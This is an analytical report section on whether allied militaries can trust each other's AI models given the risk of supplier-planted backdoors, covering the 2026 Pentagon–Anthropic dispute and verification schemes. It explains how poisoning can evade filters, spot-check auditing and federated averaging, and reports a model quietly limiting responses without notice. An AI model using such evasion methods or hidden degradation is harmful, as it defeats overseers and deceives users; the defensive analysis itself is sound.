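Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with an invented example set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers trick engineers at a leading American AI company into giving up their passwords, study the filters that screen the company's training data, and then flood public code collections with examples that will get past them. The company trains its next coding model on these examples and releases it in good faith. Its researchers don't notice for nine months. By then the model has written so much software that nobody can separate the safe code from the rest.

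The scenario is fiction, and it assumes that several difficult steps all succeed. Its relevance here is that an ally's good intentions would not have helped. A recipient has to consider both how likely the supplier is to deceive it and how well the supplier protects its own laboratory, and a trustworthy ally may have poor security. The risk also grows with the number of contributors. If five partners help to build a model and each independently has a 2% chance of having let an intruder tamper with its part, the chance that at least one has done so is

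1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

An enemy might want its backdoor to be found. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warns that adversaries could use AI to spread false information that makes allies doubt one another's commitments. A backdoor that appeared to protect the supplier's own ships could have the same effect. The recipient would find apparent proof of betrayal, and the supplier, knowing it was innocent, might see the accusation as a pretext. This is a deduction rather than a reported case, but it follows from how hard it is to tell from a model's weights who planted a backdoor.

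### When a force distrusts its own country's supplier

A military may also suspect a domestic supplier of planting a backdoor. In 2026 the Pentagon accused an American company, Anthropic, of being able to plant or activate hidden behaviour in its language model, Claude. The lawsuits that followed contain the most detailed public argument so far about what an AI supplier can do to a military customer.

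The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws.

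Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The memorandum did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this.

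Anthropic replied that it only supplies the model. It said that once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, because an update means training a new model to replace the old one. The department and outside cloud companies test each new model before it goes into service. Anthropic's restrictions on military use were promises in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce.

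At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that the company could update Claude without consent, though an audit was under way. It later shifted to the concern that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivery to suit the company's moral and political views.

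This later claim is much closer to the Trojan-horse argument, and Anthropic's evidence is weaker against it, because a model that nobody can alter after delivery can still contain a rule learned in training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the government had not explained why its own testing would miss hidden biases. That criticism is fair for biases, but such testing could easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

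But the later claim applies to any company that trains a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The evidence for distrusting Anthropic in particular was poor. Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Two days after writing it, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were very close to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. Officials who expected sabotage would hardly have acted this way.

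On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Section 3252, the law behind one of the designations, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this definition concerns covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly over a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process.

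On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the reason. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges said they had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

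By the time the court ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Katsas had suggested at the May hearing that the current version mattered little, because the military would soon need a very different one.

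Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he also set aside talk of a kill switch and asked whether the Pentagon did not still have a valid concern that the model is unpredictable. All large language models are unpredictable.

Neither court found a backdoor in Claude, and the government never claimed to have discovered one. Restrictions that a supplier announces are not a backdoor, but that distinction hardly matters under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, because a supplier can count as a risk simply for shaping the model in training, as every foreign supplier does. The government has already used the law against a company from a friendly country. According to Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, its only earlier public use was in 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with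 Russian ties.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

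## How the suspicion affects decisions to share

According to the Trojan-horse argument, the recipient should limit its use of an ally's model. Taken to its extreme, this would mean refusing every model, because no inspection can rule out a backdoor. In practice, the recipient has to decide how much risk to accept for a useful model. The public record of 2026 suggests that allied governments have been weighing risks other than backdoors.

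### A rule for accepting a model

Let p be the probability that a model contains a backdoor, B the benefit of a model that works as promised, and L the loss if someone uses the backdoor. Assume for now that anyone who plants a backdoor goes on to use it successfully. Accepting the model then pays if

(1 − p)B > pL

or, rearranged, if

p < B ÷ (B + L)

Suppose a false answer at the wrong moment would do a force 100 times as much harm as the model does good. The limit is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. In the earlier example, 2% of the models on offer had a backdoor. A clean result from a strong inspection lowered the risk to 0.23%, but one from a weak inspection lowered it only to 1.6%. The force should therefore accept the model if it passes a strong inspection, but not if it has passed only a weak one.

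The recipient can also lower L by restricting how it uses the model. If the model can suggest where a crew should look, but not what to fire at, the loss might fall to 20 times the benefit. The limit would then rise to 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%, and the recipient could accept the model without inspecting it. However, such restrictions usually reduce the benefit too. If this one halved the benefit, the loss would be 40 times what remained, and the limit would be only about 2.4%.

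The assumption that every backdoor gets used is too pessimistic, because a backdoor that never works does no harm. In the invented patrol-aircraft case, the backdoor worked about 20% of the time. At that rate, the 1% limit becomes a limit of about 5% on the probability that the model contains a backdoor.

A bigger problem is that the rule works with averages. The benefit arrives in small amounts over many years, while the loss may come in a single battle, on a day the planter chose. Ten years of saved staff time can't make up for a navy losing its main ships on the first morning of a war. Copies of a model also fail together, so fifty aircraft running the same weights would all fail to detect the same ship, whereas fifty tired operators would make different mistakes. For these reasons, a commander could reasonably give L a far higher value than an accountant would.

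Refusing a model may also offend the ally that offered it. If R is the cost of giving offence, the limit becomes

(B + R) ÷ (B + L)

If L is 100 times B, the limit doubles to about 2% when R equals B, and rises to about 11% when R is ten times B. A small country that relies on the supplier for its defence might therefore accept a model that it would reject from anyone else. It should also measure B against its next-best option, which carries some risk too. If it builds its own model, for example, outsiders can poison the public data used for training.

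### An early analysis of allies and AI

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Erik Lin-Greenberg examined what might stop allies from using AI together. Much of his answer concerns data secrecy. Allies have usually shared finished intelligence, such as a briefing, which omits the technical details of how they obtained it. Training a model takes raw images and intercepted signals in far larger quantities, and these can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot do.

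Lin-Greenberg also expects the opacity of neural networks to divide allies, because a commander can't ask a network to justify its answer the way he could ask an analyst. He cites the head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, who said publicly that he would not yet rely on AI to analyse drone video because its accuracy was inconsistent. In a 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. These doubts are about whether AI works, and apply as much to a country's own models as to an ally's.

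His discussion of data poisoning comes closest to the Trojan-horse argument. A rival could break into one ally's data, probably that of the ally with the weakest security, and poison it, which would harm every partner that trained on it. He gives the example of a traffic-sign experiment like the one by Gu and colleagues, and imagines a rival doing the same to a model that recognises military targets.

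Lin-Greenberg never considers that the ally itself might plant the backdoor, which is a little surprising because he discusses both data poisoning and allies' fears of abandonment and entrapment. The omission suggests that the idea was not prominent in public debate in 2020, though one article can't show what governments thought in private.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Mythos 5 is very good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, is a related model with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models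 off for everyone.

The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. The version it reviewed amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release. Both accounts concern what users might do with the models, not hidden behaviour in the models themselves.

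Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. Four days later the government withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted 18 days.

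In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", an export-law term for the risk that a product reaches someone other than its approved user. Fortune (2026) reports that he also described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may only have meant better safeguards, but a foreign ministry about to rely on the model would have good reason to ask whether anything in it had changed.

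American allies lost access along with everyone else. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the restrictions extended to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes. According to Chandler's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (2026), Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, but Washington reportedly did not intend to grant Britain one.

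Their complaint was about losing access. Kim (2026) wrote in *Mythos Export Controls?* that allied nations had seen that the United States could cut them off whenever it chose. Under the acceptance rule, losing access reduces B but doesn't change L. The suspension lasted 18 days, about 5% of a year, and a 5% smaller benefit would lower the 1% limit (0.99% before rounding) only to 0.94%. The same 18 days in the middle of a war would matter much more. But Anthropic hosted these models itself, and a force with the weights on its own disconnected computers would have kept them. The suspension is therefore a good reason to insist on a copy of the weights, but it isn't evidence about whether they contain a backdoor.

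### Quiet limits on a model's performance

An incident from the day before the suspension is more relevant to hidden behaviour. On 11 June Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been giving limited responses, without notice, to users suspected of trying to copy its technology. Ferren's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, connects this with the suspension and argues that allies won't adopt a model whose developer can secretly reduce its performance.

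The hidden limit resembles a backdoor in that it depended on a condition, users outside that condition would not have noticed it, and those affected were not told. However, a company can build such a limit into the software around a hosted model without altering the weights, and a recipient running its own copy would then not be subject to it. Ferren is also making a prediction, and he names no ally that refused the model for this reason.

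Ten days earlier, Gupta (2026) described a similar danger in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* and called it a "soft kill switch". A supplier could slow a hosted model down, make it slightly less accurate or replace it with an older version, and then deny it. Gupta thinks a 200-millisecond delay could ruin a strike. She adds that a buyer may know every brand name in the contract but not what the models were built to prioritise, which is close to the third premise of the Trojan-horse argument.

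Her precedent is India's purchase of the Rafale, a French fighter. France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons. The case shows how much control a supplier can keep after a sale. It is less useful as evidence that such worries stop sales, because India bought the aircraft anyway.

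### Sovereignty in Britain and Europe

European governments usually discuss these worries under the heading of "sovereign AI", which means keeping models, computers and data under national control. The movement was well under way before the suspension. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted about 40 government-backed projects in roughly 30 countries in late 2024 and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026.

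Chavez finds that governments are usually responding to six pressures. They want to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign courts, keep services running in a crisis, supervise security under their own law, develop their own industry, avoid depending on one company, and preserve their languages and culture. Fear of backdoors could fit under security, but a government can justify a national project with the other five reasons alone. Chavez also thinks some sovereignty rules are disguised trade barriers.

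Under the CLOUD Act, an American law, American courts can order a company subject to US jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, even if it stores them in Europe. A defence ministry that sends queries to a model hosted by an American company might therefore expose its plans, even if the model has no backdoor.

Brookings, an American think tank, gives more weight to distrust of US technology, companies and government. It calls this distrust a leading factor in these ambitions and says the suspension strengthened them. Distrust of US technology could include a fear of hidden behaviour, but the phrase is too broad to show that it does.

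In Britain the argument was at first about industry and national power. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment in a speech published by RUSI, a defence think tank. She wanted to stay close to the United States while working more with other middle-sized powers. After the suspension, the discussion turned to dependence. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* raised the issue of Britain's over-reliance on American technology, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described Europeans as alarmed that the White House could apparently limit access at its own discretion.

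Tinline (2026) makes the military version of the argument in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, published in Chatham House's magazine in September. He accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology but says that it comes at the expense of sovereignty. He argues that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. He is concerned with who controls the system, which has more to do with whether access could be withdrawn than with what a model might have learned in training.

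Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that worries about a "kill switch" are circulating in Westminster and that some policymakers fear deeper dependence on an ally they consider untrustworthy. The government has nevertheless kept signing agreements and is sharing more with its partners. On 22 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy that is meant to help the two countries' forces work together more easily. A month earlier, Britain had become the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military models on battlefield data.

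The main European supplier project is the defence AI alliance between Germany's Helsing and France's Mistral. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* presents it as a hedge against American control of access. The alliance also serves industrial policy by giving European companies the work. It wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a Danish or Polish force using their models would still depend on weights trained by foreigners, although it might trust those foreigners more.

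### Ankara and Izmir

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Washington lifted the controls. In the days before the summit, European allies were demanding more access to American models. Anthropic had just expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The project lets chosen organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access.

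An official told Politico, whose reporting The Next Web summarises, that the summit's closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead cyber policy at NATO, said that allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus. A summit declaration is therefore unlikely to show whether allies suspect each other's models.

Officials were more forthcoming at NATO Edge, a technology conference held in Izmir from 17 to 19 November. Major General Rainer Beeck, one of NATO's senior cyber commanders, told the news agency AFP that "the problem is the trust" when discussing how to classify data. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's work on future capabilities, listed trust in data sharing, AI agents and decision-making tools among the things that matter most. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's head of cyber and digital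 transformation, said the bottleneck was often permission, meaning classification, national rules and decisions about trust. All three statements appeared in The Times of Israel's *Integrating AI into defense, states seek delicate balance between armies and industry*.

Beeck was talking about data secrecy, and Ellermann-Kingombe mostly was too. Vandier's remark could express a fear of backdoors, or equally of ordinary mistakes, enemy hacking or unreliable contractors. AFP's article is mainly about the risk of depending on private companies. Its main example is another case of access withdrawal: Ukraine has had only restricted access to Elon Musk's Starshield satellite network.

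Düz (2026), in *NATO Edge 2026 ve NATO’nun Darwin Anı Uyarısı*, a Turkish commentary on the conference, also gives priority to data. Düz writes that allies hesitate to share data for reasons such as national sovereignty, so political as well as technical limits will determine whether NATO's digital plans succeed. NATO's communications agency still announced €2.7 billion of projects over the next two years, including AI and cloud computing, and NATO (2026) reported that its deputy secretary general, Radmila Shekerinska, had called for closer cooperation between allies and technology companies.

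### How much of this is about backdoors

One way to separate the motives is to ask whether proof that a model had no backdoors, if such proof were possible, would have settled the matter.

| Decision or statement | Stated reason | Would proof of a clean model have settled it? |
|---|---|---|
| US suspension of foreign access | Export law, prompted by a possible jailbreak | No |
| Allied complaints about the suspension | Access withdrawal | No |
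| Warnings by Ferren and Gupta about secretly reduced performance | Hidden behaviour and access withdrawal | Only if the recipient also ran its own copy |
| British debate | Access withdrawal and industrial policy | No |
| Helsing and Mistral's alliance | Access withdrawal and industrial policy | No |
| Demands before the Ankara summit | Access withdrawal | No |
| Officials at NATO Edge | Data secrecy, national rules and "trust" | Perhaps partly |

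No government or official in this record said they had refused an ally's model for fear of a backdoor. The public evidence linking refusals to this fear is little more than Ferren's prediction. The most explicit official talk of backdoors in 2026 came from the Pentagon and was about Anthropic, an American company.

The lack of publicly stated suspicion is weak evidence that the fear is absent. Defence ministries seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a product, and a ministry that suspected an ally would have a strong incentive to talk about sovereignty instead, since an open accusation would do it serious harm and it could probably prove nothing. Ministries that cite sovereignty may sometimes be acting on suspicion.

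The allies' eagerness for Mythos doesn't prove that they trust it either. They wanted it mainly to find flaws in their own software, and an engineer can check each flaw before changing anything. The loss from a false answer, L, is therefore fairly small, so under the acceptance rule even a suspicious government could sensibly take the model. Their attitude to a foreign targeting model, where L is much larger, would be better evidence of trust, but no government has described its attitude in comparable detail.

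### Why a supplier may hold back

A supplier can also have good reasons to refuse, even if it has not planted a backdoor. Sharing a model avoids handing over the raw recordings, but the model may still reveal some of their content. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner works because language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and a model trained on secret reports might repeat parts of them.

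A classifier can reveal secrets without reproducing any data. A recipient could play recordings of 30 kinds of submarine to a sonar model and note which ones it identified confidently. The results would suggest which submarines the supplier had recorded well and which it had missed. This is an inference from how classifiers work, but Lin-Greenberg describes the same worry about raw data.

An attacker who has the weights can also more easily find adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool the model. If the supplier's own forces use the same model, someone who stole it from an ally would learn how to fool both militaries' systems. The supplier could export a different version, but an ally that found out might wonder whether the supplier had made other changes, such as adding a backdoor.

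The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of ten allies has an independent 3% chance of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is about 26%. A supplier willing to share with one close ally might therefore refuse to share with a whole alliance. It may also doubt the recipient's loyalty or plans. During the Vietnam War, American officials held back intelligence from South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers in its services would pass it on. They also worried that sharing it would expose American plans that didn't match the South Vietnamese government's priorities. More recently, Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria, and a targeting model would be at least as easy to redirect.

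Law can prevent sharing even when both sides want it. The AUKUS allies, for example, had to wait for the necessary legal authority before they could receive the full target-recognition tool.

A supplier's caution can make it harder for the recipient to rule out a backdoor. White-box access, which includes the model's weights, allows a better inspection but also reveals the most about the model's data and weaknesses. If a strong inspection needs the weights and the supplier will deliver only a sealed device, the recipient in the example at the start would be left with a 1.6% risk of a backdoor after a clean result, instead of 0.23%. If it accepts a risk of at most 1%, it would have to refuse the model, even if the supplier was honest and both countries would have gained from sharing it.

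## Arrangements that would let allies share despite suspicion

Most precautions that could make an ally's model safer to accept come from ordinary computer security, where the usual threat is an outsider tampering with an honest company's product. Several are useless if the supplier planted the backdoor. Others work even then, but they tend to be expensive or to expose secrets the supplier would rather keep.

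### Signed files and hashes

A hash is a kind of checksum, typically 256 bits long, that resists forgery. Changing a single weight changes the whole code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. To sign a model, the supplier computes the hash h of the file and combines it with a private key that only the supplier holds:

signature = Sign(private key, h)

The recipient hashes the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches. This is quick even for a large model and reveals nothing about how the supplier trained it.

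Unless an intruder has stolen the private key, a valid signature shows that nobody swapped the file in transit, but it doesn't show what the file contains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) makes this point in guidance on AI supply chains issued with agencies from Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Hashes and signatures verify integrity only "against the source", so they cannot detect anything that happened before the supplier published the file.

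Signing still has some value against a dishonest supplier. If the recipient later finds a trigger, the supplier can't easily deny having sent that exact file. Two allies that received the same model can also compare hashes, and a match means the supplier did not make a special version for either of them.

For hosted models, Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model in service still matches a reference hash, ideally through a hardware channel that the host's software cannot interfere with. This check would reveal a replacement. They also warn that someone could leave the weights unchanged and put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. The recipient should therefore ask for a hash of those instructions too.

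### Bills of materials and provenance records

A bill of materials for an AI model lists the data sources, the software and any earlier model that the supplier started from. The eight agencies first published their guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. In the version published by New Zealand's NCSC, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, they tell organisations to require a bill of materials and keep it up to date. They also advise buyers to test outside data on isolated machines and to write audit rights into contracts.

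The list takes little work to produce and reveals where the data came from, but not the data itself. It helps most against outsiders. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a public dataset, every recipient can look up whether its models used it. But each supplier writes its own list, so a dishonest one can leave things out. The guidance describes backdoors clearly, but it attributes them to a "malicious actor" somewhere in the supply chain and doesn't discuss whether one of the eight governments might be that actor. The closest it comes is a warning that whoever owns or influences a supplier can affect a model's performance or bias, and that ownership can change.

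The agencies also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions, and the user assembles the product and confirms the result with a checksum. This works well for ordinary software. With AI models, small variations in hardware normally prevent two training runs from producing exactly the same weights, even with the same data and settings, so a model trained exactly as the developer described could still fail the checksum.

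A fuller provenance record would document the training itself. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might contain for every update, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds. They expect storage to be a major obstacle, and for a large language model it would be. Saving 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 200 gigabytes, so 100,000 updates would fill 20 million gigabytes. The same number of updates to an image classifier with 25 million weights at 4 bytes each would need about 10,000 gigabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks, so a force that shares small classifiers could keep such records today.

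### Proving which data produced the weights

The supplier could invent even a detailed record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) credits research on "proof of learning" with the idea that a developer should prove that training took place, instead of just publishing a hash of the result. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set a harder test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which requires the supplier to convince a verifier that a particular set of data, and no other, produced the weights. One of their reasons was that countries developing military AI may not believe each other's claims about it.

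In one scheme, the supplier gives the verifier the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then makes three kinds of check.

1. **Fix the starting point.** The supplier must derive its random seed from the data, by hashing every example and then hashing all the results together. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one example therefore changes everything, and the supplier can't work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset that would have produced it.
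2. **Look for fresh memories.** A network does slightly better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

   memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

This should jump at the first checkpoint after the supplier says it used d. Invented checkpoints don't show the jump.
3. **The verifier repeats some of the training.** It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the supplier says came next, and measures how far the result is from the supplier's next checkpoint. The distance should be small compared with how far the weights moved between the supplier's two checkpoints.

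The memory and seed checks add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the examples. Repeating stretches of training takes more computation. In tests on a language model with 124 million weights, the checks detected several ways of faking a record, such as joining two separate training runs.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor. The verifier can't check whether the model has memorised examples the supplier didn't disclose, so it could expose a small secret addition only by repeating the stretch of training that contained it. Their main experiment had 18 stretches between checkpoints. If a supplier added poisoned examples in one of them and the verifier repeated two at random, it would have an 11% chance of choosing the right one. Slight edits to the weights could also escape detection. *Open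 Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the scheme doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is not fully known in advance. It therefore couldn't be used on an air-combat agent like Centaur, which learned by practising against itself.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes checking a model during training. The method assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls the training program, the data and the machine's memory. At every update, the software records short fingerprints of the weights and the data and adds them to a signed chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. For a language model with 2 billion weights, these checks made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

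The method detected secret additions large enough to plant a backdoor almost every time, which the memory tests of Choi and colleagues could not do reliably. But the additions in this experiment were spread evenly over the training run. If k updates are dishonest and the software repeats each update with probability p, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, the chance of catching at least one dishonest update is 92% if there are 250 of them but only 5% if there are five. A careful supplier would therefore concentrate its poison in as few updates as possible, though it is unclear whether a handful would plant a lasting backdoor. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the scrambled program that does the checking. That may be reasonable for the academic researchers they mainly had in mind, but a state with a capable intelligence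 service is harder to guard against.

Both schemes leave the supplier worrying about its secrets, especially the one by Choi and colleagues, in which the verifier sees everything. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it is a short piece of mathematical evidence that a computation was done correctly, and it reveals none of the private numbers involved. In ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the supplier commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the supplier to compute answers about the committed material. For example, a navy might ask how many warships in the data are labelled "fishing boat" without seeing any photographs, though it would still have to think of the right question.

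*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a one-hour fine-tuning run would need about six weeks of proving. Trusted hardware, meaning a chip with a protected area that certifies which program it ran, is much faster, but the recipient has to trust the chip's maker, which may well be a company in the supplier's country.

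Even a perfect proof of how a model was trained cannot show that it has no backdoor. In the fine-tuning scheme of *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer can check the provider's work step by step, but has to know and trust the model that the provider started from. The checks would not catch a backdoor already in that model, or one that the provider planted through the data it declared. If that data included 300 photographs of warships with an orange cross and the label "fishing boat" among a million others, every proof would still succeed, because the provider really did train the model on those photographs.

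Training data is at least easier for the recipient to check than weights, since people can look at photographs and labels but can't read weights. The gain is smaller for language models. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 250 documents are enough to poison a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs to poison only 0.00029% of the training text. They also cite a technique called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data gets past defenders even when they know exactly what the attack's target is.

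### Training with the recipient in the room

If a supplier might tamper with a model's weights, the most direct safeguard is for the recipient to train the model itself, using the supplier's data and code. Training an image classifier takes little computing power. This arrangement prevents the supplier from secretly editing the weights or adding undeclared training examples, but the recipient must still check the declared data and the code. The supplier also has to hand over the raw recordings or pictures, which allies share models to avoid doing.

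As a compromise, the supplier could let the recipient witness the training. Choi and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to any outside network. The supplier gives the recipient only hashes of the data beforehand, then loads the data once the cluster is sealed. The recipient's engineers could then read the code, choose at random which training steps to repeat, and take away the finished weights. The supplier would wipe the machines. The two sides would have to negotiate how much of the data the engineers may see, and each restriction would leave the supplier more room to hide poisoned examples.

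Joint training, in which every partner contributes to a common model, makes it harder for one supplier to control the result in secret, but it also gives each partner a chance to poison the model. When partners pool their data, a dishonest one can slip in a few hundred bad examples. The others can inspect the data, but they may miss those examples unless they know what to look for.

When partners exchange trained weights and average them, there is less to inspect and the attack is simple. Suppose n partners start from the same weights w, and the honest ones send back something very close to w. The dishonest partner wants the common model to change by δ, so it sends w + nδ. The average is then

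[(n − 1) × w + (w + nδ)] ÷ n = w + δ

The common model gets the full planted change. In the simplified digit network, the backdoor needed a weight of 40 from the trigger unit to the score for "5". With three partners, two would send 0 for that weight and the dishonest one would send 120. (It would scale up the trigger unit's other weights in the same way.)

A weight of 120 is conspicuous, and the partners could protect themselves by taking the median of each weight instead of the average. The median of 0, 0 and 120 is 0. But partners pool their work because they know different things. If only one navy has recorded a rare submarine, its weights will differ from the others' for legitimate reasons, and taking the median will tend to discard what that navy has learned. The partners could instead limit how much anyone may change in one round, but a patient attacker would then spread the change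 over many rounds.

### Joint testing and neutral evaluators

Allies already have agreements for testing each other's equipment. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) counts eleven countries, including Australia, Britain, France and Germany, that have bilateral test and evaluation agreements with the United States. It also lists a joint programme of five English-speaking countries. Under these agreements, one country can pay to use another's test sites, borrow its testing tools and send staff to work there.

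She proposed using them for AI and having allies buy testing from each other as a service. She thought purpose-built joint sites might be better technically, but countries would have to agree on budgets first. She also argued that a system that behaves predictably in an unfamiliar setting gives allies more reason to trust it than one that has passed only American tests.

Allies have since done some of this. The AUKUS partners have tried out their sonobuoy algorithms on one another's aircraft and in one another's exercises. NATO has set up an innovation accelerator, DIANA, which has a network of test centres in member countries. It has also set up a review board to work on a certification standard for responsible AI. These efforts mainly address performance, interoperability and responsible use.

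Such tests will probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, whoever owns the site. But a supplier that hosts the tests can learn what the recipient looks for. Stanley-Lockman's agreements would let a recipient test the model at a third country's site instead.

A third country could also evaluate the model for both sides. The supplier would give it the weights, and perhaps the data, on condition that the recipient never sees them. The recipient would give it a sealed detection program and a list of the payloads it fears most, neither of which the supplier would see. The evaluator would run the program on the model and report a score. NIST did something similar in the TrojAI programme, when it ran sealed detectors on models that the research teams could not inspect.

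This would give the recipient some of the benefits of white-box access without exposing the supplier's model to it. The difficulty is finding an evaluator with enough expertise to run the tests properly, enough security to hold two countries' secrets, and enough independence to report unwelcome findings. Few allies of the United States could report a suspected American backdoor without worrying about their own supply of weapons. The score would also be only as reliable as the detection methods.

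### Using a model that might have a backdoor

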